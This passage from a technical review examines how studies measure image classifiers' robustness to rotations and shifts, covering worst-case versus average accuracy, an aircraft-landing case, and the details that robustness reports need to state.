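Studies from 2025 and 2026 use different tests. *Rotation-Robust Regression with Convolutional Model Trees* (2026) plots accuracy on MNIST digits against the angle of rotation. *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* (2025), which deals with medical images and photographs of moths, adds rotated and rescaled pictures to the test set. *Alias-Free ViT* searches a stated grid for the worst shift.

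An accuracy curve shows how performance changes with the angle but says little about the worst case. If a classifier has accuracy aᵢ at each of m tested angles, the share of pictures it gets right at all of them lies between

1 − [(1 − a₁) + … + (1 − a_m)] and the smallest aᵢ,

or between zero and the smallest aᵢ if the first expression is negative. With 95 per cent accuracy at each of 20 angles, the share could be anything from 0 to 95 per cent. It depends on whether the same pictures fail every time or different ones fail at each angle. An evaluator who has made such a curve already has the data to settle this, and only needs to count the pictures that never failed.

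In their study of aircraft landing software, Theau and Ducoffe report more of what a reader needs. They compare three searches, give the range of roll angles and say that they filled the corners with reflections, though they don't name the interpolation method. But they call the roll angles at which an attack failed to break the system a "guaranteed robustness zone". A failed attack doesn't guarantee robustness, since GeoRobust broke the system at angles where the gradient attack had failed.

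They also count a system as broken only at the angle where more than 90 per cent of images fail. Just below that angle, almost 90 per cent may fail, which few people would call robust. For a safety case, the angle at which the first 1 per cent of images fail would be more useful.

They also report that GeoRobust cut the search range by over 80 per cent within ten rounds, and they describe the discarded parts as mathematically safe. But the underlying algorithm, DIRECT, only postpones searching those parts and returns to all of them if it runs long enough. They propose passing the remaining fifth to an exact verifier, but the verifier would have to check the other four fifths as well to prove the system robust.

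### Evidence for aviation safety

According to Theau and Ducoffe, aviation guidelines require validation with "strong prior coverage" for safety-critical components. This presumably means that the evidence must cover all the conditions in which the system will operate. Their roll angles of up to 5° correspond to ordinary crosswinds and light turbulence, which the system has to withstand. Angles of 10° to 15° correspond to heavy turbulence and tight manoeuvres, and 20° to 30° to extreme events such as severe wind shear.

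A gradient attack is poor evidence that the full range of angles has been searched, however many steps it takes, because all of its steps may fall within a degree or two of the start. A grid with 1° spacing tests within half a degree of every angle in the range. A proof covers every angle, but only for rotations made by software, not for those caused by a tilting camera.

The amount of evidence needed also depends on how serious a mistake would be. Durand and colleagues followed aviation recommendations and chose a low-criticality task for their runway test. The network only reports whether the runway is visible, and the pilot decides whether to continue the approach or go around. Even for this task, they could certify only 1 per cent of the pictures for rotations of up to 1°. A certified share this low is very weak support for a claim of coverage, though it doesn't prove that the network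 is fragile.

Coverage also requires a definition of failure. Theau and Ducoffe chose their limit of 1,000 metres themselves. An assessor would want to derive the limit from the landing procedure, since a much smaller position error could matter close to the ground.

### What a report needs to state

Many reports leave out details that can greatly change a robustness figure. These are the main ones, with examples of their effect.

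| What to state | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Whether the classifier votes over several copies | Voting changed the grid accuracy of standard networks from 26.02% to 18.80% on MNIST and from 2.82% to 7.85% on CIFAR-10 |
| Which pictures the percentage refers to | For rotations of up to 10° on CIFAR-10, *TSS* certified 70.6% of all test pictures, or 84.9% of those labelled correctly before rotation |
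| The shape of the allowed range | A limit of 20 pixels allows 1,681 whole-pixel shifts if it applies to each direction, but 1,257 if it applies to the distance |
| The exact transformation formula | A nominal rotation of 20° can be a real one of 22° |
| Interpolation, padding and what the software receives | The same two networks had 83.05% or 44.88% grid accuracy |
| The search, including its spacing, starts, steps and total evaluations | A grid with 7,500 points instead of 775 lowered accuracy by up to 2.5 points |

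To rotate by γ and scale by λ, one would multiply both the sines and the cosines in the rotation matrix by λ, but the matrix printed by Wang and colleagues multiplies only the cosines. With their matrix, a nominal rotation of 20° and a scale factor of 0.9 turn the picture by 22.0° and scale it by 0.91. Anyone who repeated the test with the usual formula would therefore search a slightly different set of pictures.

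The largest effect in the table comes from an experiment by Yang and colleagues. They trained one network to estimate how a picture had been rotated and shifted, and another to classify the corrected picture. Grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 44.88 per cent when they corrected the picture the attacker had already transformed, and 83.05 per cent when they subtracted the estimate from the attacker's angle and shift and transformed the original only once. The second procedure requires the original picture, which a deployed system usually doesn't have.

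Publishing a network's weights helps others check a claim, but it may not be enough. Wang and colleagues loaded the ImageNet network that *TSS* published for rotations and measured 20.8 per cent accuracy on unaltered pictures, whereas *TSS* reports 46.2 per cent. They concluded that they had failed to load the network properly and dropped the comparison. A small set of pictures with their expected scores would let others detect such a problem immediately.

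Evaluators could also publish the most damaging transformation found for each image. Anyone could then confirm a failure by running the model once, and later studies could add new failures to the list, lowering the upper bound on robust accuracy without repeating the earlier searches.

### Does the worst case matter in ordinary use?

Some applications have no attacker. A scanner that reads handwritten digits receives pages at whatever angle people insert them, and nobody searches for the worst one. Average accuracy under realistic transformations is then a better guide than worst-case accuracy to how many digits the scanner will misread. The two can differ widely. The standard MNIST network is 94.23 per cent accurate under one random transformation, but 26.02 per cent accurate when a grid search picks the worst transformation for each image.

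The argument is sound for a single picture when a mistake is tolerable, but it requires knowing how often each transformation occurs. Engstrom and colleagues drew angles uniformly up to 30°, so half of them exceeded 15°. If real angles follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5°, only about 0.3 per cent exceed 15°, and the uniform test is much too harsh.

Which network is better can also depend on the share of pictures that are transformed. On ImageNet, the standard network was 10 points more accurate than the one trained on random transformations when pictures were upright, and 5.2 points less accurate when they were randomly transformed. The network trained on transformations is therefore the better choice only if at least about two thirds of the pictures are transformed.

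A third ImageNet network, trained with worst-of-10, was more accurate than the other two on both upright pictures (76.14 per cent) and randomly transformed ones (73.19 per cent). Training for the worst case can thus improve average accuracy too. Yang and colleagues prove that if small rotations and shifts never change the correct label, then with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss also has the lowest ordinary loss. Real training sets are limited, so worst-case and ordinary performance can still conflict in practice.

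Ordinary use can also try many transformations, much as a search does. If 1 per cent of transformations fool a classifier on some object, and a camera records 100 frames at independent angles, the chance of at least one error is 63 per cent. Successive frames are usually similar, which lowers this figure, and a system that combines several frames can tolerate an occasional error. But where one wrong label can cause an accident, average accuracy understates the risk. Engstrom and colleagues argue that robustness is a concern even without an attacker, because a few random tries are enough to find failures.

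None of this justifies using spatial PGD, which measures neither the average nor the worst case. To measure the average, an evaluator should draw transformations at random from a realistic distribution and report the sampling error.

Engstrom and colleagues also plot a curve that shows both the worst-case and the average failure rate. It gives the share of correctly classified pictures that fail at or above each percentage of the grid points. On the standard MNIST network, about 74 per cent of these pictures fail at one or more points, but only about 10 per cent fail at a fifth or more. The start of the curve is the worst-case rate, and the area under it is the average over the grid. A grid search already produces the data for this curve, so reporting both measures needs no further evaluations.
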